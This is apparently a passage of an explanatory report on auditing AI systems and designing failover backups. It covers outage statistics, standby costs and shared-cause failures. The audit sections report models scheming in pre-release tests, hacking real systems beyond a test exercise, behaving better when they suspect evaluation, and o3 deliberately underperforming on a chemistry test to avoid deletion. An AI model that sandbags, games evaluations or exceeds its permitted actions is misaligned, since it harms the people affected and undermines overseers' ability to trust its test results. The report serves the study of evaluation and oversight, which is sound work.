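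This was not a randomised experiment, and the three companies may already have been working on the problem. But the gap between these companies and their rivals is hard to explain if publicity made no difference, and it suggests that the rivals did not act on the findings until someone tested them too. The method is also narrow. It worked on products anyone could buy and test, and the companies fixed the error the auditors had measured. It could not settle whether the police, for example, should use face recognition at all.

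Amazon disputed the findings about its software. In June 2020 it suspended police use of its face-recognition service. That same week, IBM said it would leave the general-purpose face-recognition business, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police without a federal law. The protests after the murder of George Floyd probably explain the timing better than a study from the previous year, although critics could cite its figures.

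### What outside testers found in frontier models

In the best-known case of outsiders finding a flaw before a model's release, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic said it had since fixed the underlying fault, and released a later version that May. Its own staff had also noticed that early versions followed harmful instructions too willingly, so Apollo had not simply found what insiders had missed. Apollo's warning applied to the early version, and readers had to rely largely on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the fix worked.

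ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user, is a clearer case of outsiders catching something new. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the product was already on sale, so the company's internal testers had missed them before release.

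Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test sessions. In August, while gathering records to share with METR for its review, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Without METR's review, Anthropic might have found the fourth incident later or not at all.

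The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the usual safeguards switched off and internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 attempts the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This was a serious finding about the model, but it also showed that an audit can do harm. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

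A broader measure is how long AISI's testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this time rose from minutes for one generation of models to several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Developers had worked on their safeguards both with AISI and independently, so the figure does not show how much of the increase was due to AISI. Its testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

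These cases show that outsiders can find serious flaws, but not how often they do. Developers usually control what becomes public, and a company can more easily announce a flaw it repaired in a day than one it decided not to fix. Testers are also short of resources. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from rapid development, the rising price of computing power, and abilities that are getting harder to measure.

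### Models that suspect a test

In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day and switch them off afterwards. The rechecks were unannounced. Developers and auditors of AI models face a similar problem, because the most capable models can often detect that they are being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's post,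 that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

The 96% figure counts runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test. It does not measure whether the model then behaved differently. Anthropic's own research comes closer to measuring this. Its investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour tests and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of sessions. The comparable figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the other test results for the effect of awareness.

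A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice chose a line and a task likely to show a difference, so the exact figures mean little for other situations. Still, an auditor who tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would have reported a much more honest model.

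A model can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test that came with a note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted answers that earned a failing score. An auditor testing whether a model knows enough chemistry to be dangerous could wrongly conclude from such a result that it does not.

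An audit can still produce useful evidence when the model suspects a test. Good behaviour under that suspicion reveals little about how the model will behave at other times, but the suspicion is a poor excuse for bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's hacking incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real.

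Auditors can run the same task with and without signs of a test and report the difference, as peralice did. This needs no special access. With deeper access, they can look for signs that the model suspects a test but doesn't say so. They can also study records of ordinary use, where there is no test to detect. Because the newest models may detect tests, a black-box audit at AAL-1 is less reassuring for them than it would have been for models a few years ago.

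If a triage system is a conventional statistical model that turns symptoms and vital signs into a risk score, it will give the same patient the same score whether an auditor or a nurse enters the details. The hospital needs to worry about the system behaving differently during an audit only if the supplier built it on a general-purpose model. Even then, a test on real past records in their usual format should look much like normal use.

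### Audits that expire, and audits that never happened

Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that current practice depends on developers freezing a model after training, so that people use the same version the evaluators tested. If a system keeps learning from its users, it soon differs from that version, and no single audit before release can cover the later ones.

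For most organisations, the problem is ordinary configuration drift. New York requires an audit once a year, but a supplier can update its ranking tool the week after the auditor leaves. The buyer can reduce the risk by making sure the audit report names the version tested and agreeing with the supplier which changes will require a new test. For the triage system, these changes might include a new underlying model or a change to the score at which a patient counts as urgent, but not a new colour scheme.

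Some audits are worthless because the auditor did not do the work. Gujarat's cut-price reports are the best-measured example, but this also happens in professions with much closer supervision. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission permanently suspended the accounting firm BF Borgers, whose audits and reviews had been used in more than 1,500 company filings. The clients' reports looked normal, but according to the commission, staff had copied old audit papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place.

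The New York findings are milder. Nobody has shown that the auditors there invented results, and the 17 problems the Comptroller's staff identified were only potential breaches. But some employers posted the same report as their software supplier. The 18 reports the students found included only 13 different ones, although the city's rules let employers pool their data only if each contributes some of its own. A job applicant who read a shared report might have learned how the software treated people in general, but very little about how it treated that company's applicants.

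A buyer can catch the worst cases without much expertise. If a quote is too low to pay for the promised tests, as it was in Gujarat, the auditor probably won't run them. The buyer can ask which cases the auditor tested, on what dates and with which version, and then repeat some of them. The regulator's scheme in Gujarat rechecked one reading in five. If an auditor had tested the triage system on 500 patient records, rechecking the same share would mean repeating 100, which two nurses could probably do in a day or two.

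## How a failover system works and what it costs

A failover system has to act while the failure is still happening, whereas an audit can take weeks. It detects the fault, decides whether to switch, redirects the work to a standby system, gives that system the data it needs, and returns the work to the main system after the repair.

### From the first error to the switch back

Outages are fairly easy to detect, because the monitor gets an error or no reply. The organisation should run the monitor itself, because suppliers often announce outages late. A 24-minute ChatGPT outage on 20 August 2026 was already over when OpenAI acknowledged it, 39 minutes after users began reporting it, according to Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*. Six days earlier, users had trouble reaching Anthropic's own status page for about three hours (Anthropic, 2026).

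A fluent wrong answer is much harder to detect because it looks like a right one, so the monitor needs something to compare it with. The hospital could send its triage system 20 invented patients every hour and compare the system's ranking with a correct one that doctors had agreed in advance. This would catch faults that affect many patients but miss most of those that affect few. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Even if every affected request had produced a visible error, 20 random test requests would have had about a 15% chance of catching the fault at first and a 97% chance in the worst hour.

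The hospital could also run a second model alongside the first and compare their rankings, but it would have to pay for both, and a doctor would have to settle the disagreements. Or it could watch the overall share of patients ranked as urgent, although a flu outbreak would change that too. All these signals are ambiguous, so a person usually has to confirm that the answers are wrong, and if that takes a week, starting the standby in a second rather than an hour makes little difference.

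The next step is deciding whether to switch. A monitor that switches after one failed request will keep moving work back and forth needlessly, but if it waits too long, the standby is little use. On 24 August 2026, Claude users had login trouble twice, for six minutes and then eight. A rule of three failed checks a minute apart would have triggered a switch both times, while a rule of ten would not have triggered one either time. Automatic switching makes sense for a clear outage. For suspected wrong answers, a false alarm could move every patient to a weaker system, so the hospital might prefer that a senior nurse decide.

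Failover has an advantage over repair because staff can switch to a standby without knowing what went wrong. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a ChatGPT outage from April 2024 in which engineers needed two hours and 43 minutes to identify the cause but only ten minutes to fix it. A customer with a working standby could have switched long before the diagnosis was complete.

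The Amazon Web Services guide *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* describes two common ways to redirect work to a standby system. One changes the internet address behind the service's name, but other computers may keep using a stored copy of the old address for a while. The other keeps the address the same and redirects traffic inside the network, which avoids that delay. With either method, the standby needs enough capacity. An account with a small request limit may work in a test and then refuse most of the real load. To keep mass retries from using up the limit, *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) recommends making each program wait longer after each failure, with some random variation.

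The standby also needs to pick up where the main system stopped. A triage standby needs the list of patients already waiting, and a chatbot needs the conversation so far. Pandey and Singh describe an 11-second outage after which the backup model replied promptly but without any of the earlier conversation, so the user had to start again even though all the health checks were normal. In the 750 failovers they then staged, the backup recalled a fact from earlier in the conversation 99.2% of the time when the router forwarded the whole conversation, and almost never when it forwarded only the latest message.

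That comparison exaggerates the benefit. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that makes such routers, deliberately wrote the weaker version to discard the history. They say that requests in the usual format already contain the whole conversation, and that at least one popular gateway forwards the identical request to the backup. The experiment shows the damage from losing the history but not how often commercial gateways lose it.

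Many organisations continuously copy data changes to the standby to keep it up to date. If a fault deletes half the patient list, the copying process may delete the same records from the standby too. AWS therefore recommends also keeping dated backups, so that staff can restore the data from before the damage.

Switching back too early can cause a second disruption. On 10 June 2026, Google's Gemini chatbot began failing for some users at about 10:10 UTC. ThousandEyes' *Google Gemini Outage Analysis* (2026) reports that it seemed to recover at about 17:25 but got worse again at about 21:15. It's safer to return a small share of the work first and wait a few hours before moving the rest. Staff then have to copy whatever the standby recorded back to the main system. They also need a clear notice that the standby is running, or they may forget to switch back. The users of Wu's assistant had no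 such notice.

### Cold, warm and hot standbys

How ready the standby needs to be depends on how long the organisation can wait and how much recent data it can lose. NIST calls the first limit the recovery time objective, which is the longest a system can be unavailable before the effect on the organisation's work becomes unacceptable. The second is the recovery point objective, the moment before the failure to which staff must be able to restore the data. The drafting firm might accept two days without its assistant and the loss of a day's drafts. The hospital might accept ten minutes without its triage system, but it can't lose any patient's data.

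The recovery time objective should leave time to enter the records kept on paper during the outage. If the emergency department can cope on paper for an hour, and entering the forms afterwards takes 15 minutes, the system needs to be back within 45 minutes.

NIST's 2010 descriptions of cold, warm and hot standbys refer to buildings. A cold site has space, electricity and network connections but no computers, a warm site has some or all of the equipment, and a hot site has everything, including staff. The same categories also apply to rented cloud servers.

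| Standby | What the organisation maintains in the cloud | Time to take over | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Saved copies of the software and data | Hours, up to about a day | Low |
| Warm | Current data and a switched-off or smaller copy of the system | Minutes to hours | Medium |
| Hot | A complete copy, running all the time | Seconds to minutes | Medium to high |

The cost ratings come from NIST, and the upper limit for a cold standby comes from AWS's *Defining your DR strategy*. Companies use the labels differently. AWS uses "warm standby" only for a smaller copy that is already running and can take some work immediately. If the servers are off but the data is current, AWS calls it a "pilot light".

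*When high availability hurts sustainability* (Rogers, 2025), a report from the data-centre research group Uptime Institute, compares the cost of several designs for an ordinary cloud application and calculates their downtime from 2024 outage records. A failover copy in a second data centre in the same region added 14% to the cost of an unprotected application, and downtime averaged 2.9 hours a year. A pilot light in a different region added 50%, with downtime of 2.6 hours. Running complete copies in both regions all the time gave similar availability for about twice the extra cost of the pilot light.

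On average, then, an organisation that paid for the pilot light instead of the nearby copy would gain only about 18 minutes of uptime a year. The difference was much larger in the worst-performing regions, where downtime was 10.8 hours with the nearby copy and 5.3 hours with the pilot light. The extra money mainly protects against the failure of a whole region.

These percentages come from a model of one small application on AWS, and AI systems can cost much more or much less to protect. An organisation that runs a large model on its own specialised processors might have to buy nearly as many again for a hot standby. One that pays a supplier for each request can open an account with a second supplier and pay very little until it needs the backup. Most of the cost is then staff time, because staff must adapt the instructions to the second model, test it on the organisation's own cases and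 repeat the tests when either model changes.

Many organisations can wait for the supplier to fix the problem. AWS's *Multi-Region fundamental 1* suggests only a small subset of a typical company's applications need a standby in a second region. For the others, waiting may be better unless they have to recover within minutes or a few hours. AWS's advice to wait is fairly credible because it would earn more if customers rented capacity in a second region.

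### What can replace an AI model

A second provider's model is usually the closest substitute in ability. Software can translate requests into the format the second model expects, but the model will still behave differently. It may refuse different requests, make different mistakes or ignore an instruction that the first model followed. If the hospital's model scores patients from 1 to 10 and 7 or above counts as urgent, the second model might give a 5 to a patient the first would score 7. The hospital would then have to set a new threshold. It would also have to check beforehand that it may send patient records to the second company.

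An older version of the same model will be more familiar as a backup, and it is a good choice when a new version has made the answers worse. It lacks the newer version's improvements, including any corrections of earlier mistakes. It is also less reliable in an outage because it normally runs with the same provider. According to Anthropic's records, the company traced errors on 19 August 2026 to two of its models, so customers could probably have used another. The records also show that users had trouble logging in on 16 August, when changing models would not have helped.

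A program with fixed rules can run on a computer inside the hospital without any outside supplier. It might add up points for each patient's pulse, breathing, temperature and blood pressure, then put the patients with the highest scores first. Staff can test it thoroughly, and it always gives the same answer for the same numbers. But it can't use a nurse's note that a patient looks grey and is sweating. The drafting firm's equivalent would be a folder of standard letters, which wouldn't help with an unusual request.

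Trained staff can handle such details and notice when something seems wrong, but they work slowly. If a nurse needs three minutes to assess a patient on paper, a department that receives 40 patients an hour needs two nurses for the job, and they have to come from other duties. Staff who have relied on the software for years may also be out of practice, so they need regular drills.

The hospital can measure these losses in advance by testing each option on the same few hundred past cases and comparing the results with the patients' final diagnoses. For the staff option, it could give the cases to nurses who have not seen the software's ranking.

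### When a system can safely stop

A shop's chatbot can be fail-safe. If it breaks, it can stop answering and show a phone number. It should do the same when it detects good evidence that its answers are wrong. Customers lose some time, but that is usually better than getting an invented refund policy.

A driverless car can't just shut down in traffic, because nobody would be steering, and even a controlled stop in a fast lane could cause a crash. The car has to be fail-operational, at least until it reaches a safe place. Cold and warm standbys are far too slow for this. At 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, a car travels 90 metres during a three-second switch. The backup has to be running already and able to control the steering and brakes. It also needs its own power supply, so that a single power failure doesn't stop both computers.

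However, the car's backup can be simpler than the main system. It only needs to slow the car down, avoid other vehicles and get off the road, not finish the journey. A fail-operational design may therefore need very fast failover but only a few minutes of limited service.

The triage system falls between these examples. The emergency department has to keep assessing patients, but the software can stop if nurses are ready to take over with a paper form. The hospital should therefore ask first whether the work can stop, and then whether the software can. The same model could be fail-safe in one hospital but need a hot standby in another with too few nurses to manage without it.

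### The arithmetic of two services

A service that is up 99.5% of the time is down for 43.8 hours a year. If a second service has the same record and its failures are independent of the first, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%. That comes to about 13 minutes a year.

The 13-minute figure assumes an instant switch. Suppose the 43.8 hours consist of about 44 outages of an hour each, and every switch takes five minutes. The organisation would then lose about 220 minutes a year to switching, far more than the 13 minutes it loses when both services are down. Cutting the switching time to one minute would save nearly three hours a year, while adding a third provider would save at most 13 minutes.

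The figure also assumes that the two services fail independently. A fault in something they both depend on would break that assumption, and so would heavy demand on both at the same hours. Chu and colleagues found that failures at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays and peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. In the extreme case, if all 43.8 hours of each service's yearly downtime fell at random within those weekday hours, the time both were down would rise from 13 minutes to about 55 minutes a year.

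### How often AI services go down

The companies publish their own availability figures. The last column below shows the downtime each rate would produce over a year. An API lets other companies' software use a model, and claude.ai is Anthropic's chatbot.

| Service | Period | Availability | Equivalent yearly downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
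| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 7.9 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 103 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 73 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 56 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 47 hours |

These numbers can overstate the availability a particular customer gets. OpenAI (2026) warns that its figures combine all models, subscription types and kinds of error. Chu and colleagues explain that operators such as OpenAI also count each minute of a partial outage as only 0.3 minutes of a full one. On that basis, Claude's availability between July 2023 and August 2024 was 99.84%, but it would have been about 99.5% for a customer affected by every partial outage.

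Outage.Report, which draws on user reports, counted 22 ChatGPT incidents totaling about 22.5 hours in the 12 months to 3 September 2026. That is about 99.74% availability, lower than the company's own figure for the winter. Both figures could be correct, because they cover different periods and a burst of complaints may come from users in only a few countries.

The longest broad failure in the 2026 records cited here was the first part of Gemini's June outage, which lasted about seven and a quarter hours. Claude had two incidents of more than four hours within three days in August. On 13 November, it had about two hours of login trouble and, an hour later, two and a half hours of problems across the chatbot, the API and the coding assistant (Anthropic, 2026). Narrower failures can last much longer. A fault at Microsoft that week disrupted Claude's access to customers' Microsoft email and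 calendars for more than 24 hours, although Claude itself was mostly working.

Outages have become more frequent for some services. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis by Ookla, which runs the complaint-tracking site Downdetector. Ookla counted the days when a service received more than ten times its usual number of US complaints. Across four leading AI apps, it found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two. The measure tends to exaggerate problems at a fast-growing service because the usual number of complaints is based on a time when the service had fewer users. But Anthropic's own figures for the following months also show much more downtime than OpenAI reported for the winter.

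Most failures are too short for a slow standby to help much. In Chu and colleagues' data, which end in August 2024, the typical incident took about an hour to resolve, and more than 90% were over within ten hours. A cold standby that needed six hours to start would have been too late for most of them. A cold standby, or a manual procedure that staff can sustain, is most useful for the 6% to 8% of incidents that lasted more than a day.

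Whether a failover system helps also depends on what causes the incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. A second copy on separate equipment can help with those. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into four groups, one of which was faults in a model's configuration. A standby with the same settings would have the same faults.

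Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers and suggest using one provider as backup for another. Their daily counts mostly support this, but ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude had one, compared with about three expected from its overall record. The numbers are small, the shared weekday pattern may explain some of the excess, and two outages on the same day need not overlap. The companies' APIs failed on the same day only once. More recently, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the companies had identified no common cause.

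A second product from the same provider is a much weaker backup than one from a different provider. When one of Anthropic's services had an outage, each of its other services had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. When ChatGPT had an outage, OpenAI's API had one on the same day about half the time.

### Losing a provider for other reasons

An organisation can also lose a model that is working perfectly, because developers retire old models as they release new ones. If they give notice, customers can choose a replacement, repeat their tests and switch over at a quiet time. The backup is easier to forget. If the hospital didn't test its backup model for a year, staff could discover during an outage that the supplier had withdrawn it.

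A provider can also suspend a customer's account, as Google Cloud did in May 2026 to Railway, a company that runs other businesses' software. Barua cites the case in *H1 2026 Cloud and SaaS Reliability Report* as an example of the new kinds of failure that automation has created. The customer's engineers can't restore a suspended account, so the customer has to persuade the provider to do it. A standby under the same account would be lost as well.

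Governments can also exclude a provider. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step that can shut a company out of defence work. A contractor that had to stop using Claude as a result could not switch to an older Claude model or buy Claude through another cloud company, because the restriction would apply to Anthropic as the supplier.

A legal exclusion could last for years, so the replacement has to be good enough for permanent use. A rule-based triage score that is adequate for an afternoon might not be good enough for that. The organisation should also keep its own copies of its instructions, test cases and records, since it may lose access to the account that holds them.

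## Why a backup can fail along with the main system

A main system and its standby can fail together because they may share software, suppliers, staff or the same bad input. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event disables both, and they describe the risk with the beta factor, the share of failures that hit both systems. Two services that are each up 99.5% of the time would both be down for only 13 minutes a year if their failures were independent, but shared causes can make that time longer.

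Suppose a main service and its backup are each down for 43.8 hours a year, and 10% of that time comes from shared outages. The shared outages last 4.4 hours. The rest of the two services' downtime overlaps by chance for about 11 minutes, so both are down for about 4.6 hours a year, some twenty times as long as if all their outages were independent. Adding a third provider with the same weakness would remove most of the 11 minutes but none of the 4.4 hours.

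Even a beta factor of 1% would triple the joint downtime, to 39 minutes. But a backup with a beta factor of 10% still prevents almost 90% of the downtime, so it may be well worth having. The 10% is only an illustration, because the real value for AI providers cannot be estimated from Chu and colleagues' daily outage counts.

### Two backups with the same software

On 4 June 1996, the European Space Agency's first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after lift-off. It measured its position and movement with two guidance units that had identical hardware and software (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996). One was active, and the other was a hot standby that the flight computer would switch to immediately if the active one failed.

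The software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed much faster, and a number related to that speed grew too large for the space the programmers had reserved for it. The standby unit shut down in response to the error, and the same error shut down the active unit about 0.05 seconds later, according to BTW Media. The flight computer had no working unit to switch to.

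Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense when a part has broken, because the other unit is probably healthy, but not when both units contain the same design error. The calculation that failed was not useful after lift-off, and ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends switching that function off at that point. It also recommends never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. Furniss reported in Flight International that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million.

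NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, had a backup for its flight-planning system in a separate location with its own power and data feeds, but BTW Media reports that the two had the same hardware and software. On 28 August 2023, the system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route involved two places with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in the United States and Deauville in France. This ambiguity contributed to the system calculating that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. The software could not handle that result and stopped processing flight plans. The backup then received the same plan and stopped within about 20 seconds.

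A third copy of the NATS software would have failed on the same flight plan. Controllers kept the aircraft safe but had to restrict traffic, and engineers did not apply a fix until the sixth hour, according to The Stack. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, About Manchester reports. NATS later added filters to block flight plans with the same problem, according to Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK's air traffic control outage*.

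The hospital's triage system could fail in the same way if an unusual patient record crashed it and the router sent that record to an identical standby. A safer router would set aside any record that crashes the main system and alert a nurse to assess that patient by hand. The standby could then handle everyone else.

### Programs by separate authors

An organisation could avoid running identical software in both systems by having a separate team write the backup. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 tests before entering the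 experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases. Of these programs, 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes. The programs had to check, for example, whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately tend to go wrong in the same places.

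Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccurate statements in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent repeat supports the main finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents that used 23 models and three programming languages. Two or more of the 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

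Separate programs were still useful. Ron and his co-authors tried every group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times, about two-thirds fewer. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed.

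A standby would probably benefit less than these figures suggest. In a vote, all the programs run every time, and the majority can correct a wrong answer immediately, without anyone having to notice it.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

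When models were wrong, those from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is awkward for a buyer, who will want both the main model and the backup to be accurate.

Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so these percentages do not measure how often two models are wrong at the same time. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially plausible wrong option. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured joint failure more directly, using open-ended maths questions. All 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 5.2% of the questions wrong. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but none of the 67 models would have helped as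 a backup on those questions.

Adding more models can even make the answers worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

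Comparing two models is less likely to reveal errors when both have the same flaw. If both of a hospital's models learned from medical records that understate heart attacks in women, both might rank the urgency of a woman's chest pain too low. Their agreement would look reassuring, and switching from one to the other would not help her.

### A shared network

Two providers can also go down together while both their models are working. Cloudflare provides security and other internet services for about a fifth of all websites (Semafor, *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet*, 2025). It had a major outage on 18 November 2025. That morning, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed ChatGPT, Claude and Character AI among the services for which users were reporting more problems.

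Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions that caused a query to return duplicate entries. The duplicates doubled the size of a file that the company uses to distinguish people from automated programs. The file exceeded a fixed limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software failed. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its entire network every few minutes to respond quickly to attacks. These updates also spread the fault, so having many machines in many places gave little protection.

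The main disruption lasted from 11:20 to 14:30 UTC. If two AI providers that each have 43.8 hours of downtime a year were both unavailable throughout, this one event would account for about 7% of each provider's annual total. A beta factor of 10% is therefore plausible. A customer who chose OpenAI as the main provider and Anthropic as the backup might still have lost both, even though they are separate companies with separate models.

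### What can go wrong in the switch

A backup may be running when the main system fails and still do the job badly. Engineers often adjust a prompt, the written instructions for a model, until one model behaves well. Suppose the hospital's main model sometimes overlooked chest pain, so engineers repeated the warning about it three times. A backup model that needed only one warning, given the same prompt, might rank every patient with a sore chest as urgent, which would make the queue much less useful.

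Safety filters can have the same problem. A shop might block phrases that its first model tends to use when it invents a refund policy, but a second model might invent the same policy in different words and get past the filter. Or the first provider might screen out abusive requests on its own servers, so the shop never built a screen and would lose that protection when it switched providers.

During the outage, Cloudflare moved two of its own services to an older version of its routing software. This reduced the damage but did not fix the fault, because the oversized file affected the older version too. The older version scored every visitor as an automated program instead of returning errors. Customers who blocked such programs would have turned away real people, with no error to alert them.

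Staff may also be unable to reach the controls they need. Most Cloudflare customers could not log in to the company's dashboard during the outage, because the login page depended on a service that had failed too. At NATS, the system's design made it hard to verify a remote engineer's password, according to Newswav. The engineer took 90 minutes to reach the site.

An untested standby may already be broken. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-five chance that something, such as an expired password, disables the hospital's standby without anyone noticing. If staff test it once a year, a fault will go undetected for six months on average, so the standby will be unavailable about 10% of the time. That adds about 4.4 hours to the time both systems are down, as much as a beta factor of 10% would. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 22 minutes.

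### When staff are the backup

Nurses using paper forms do not depend on the triage system's software, supplier or network, so they might seem an ideal backup, as long as they stay in practice.

The best-known evidence on whether AI erodes such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths, but used it only on some days. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

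The AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out such explanations. Even in examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before the AI was introduced. A change in the patients or the workload could explain this, although heavy reliance on the AI might too.

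In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied in the same issue that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions.

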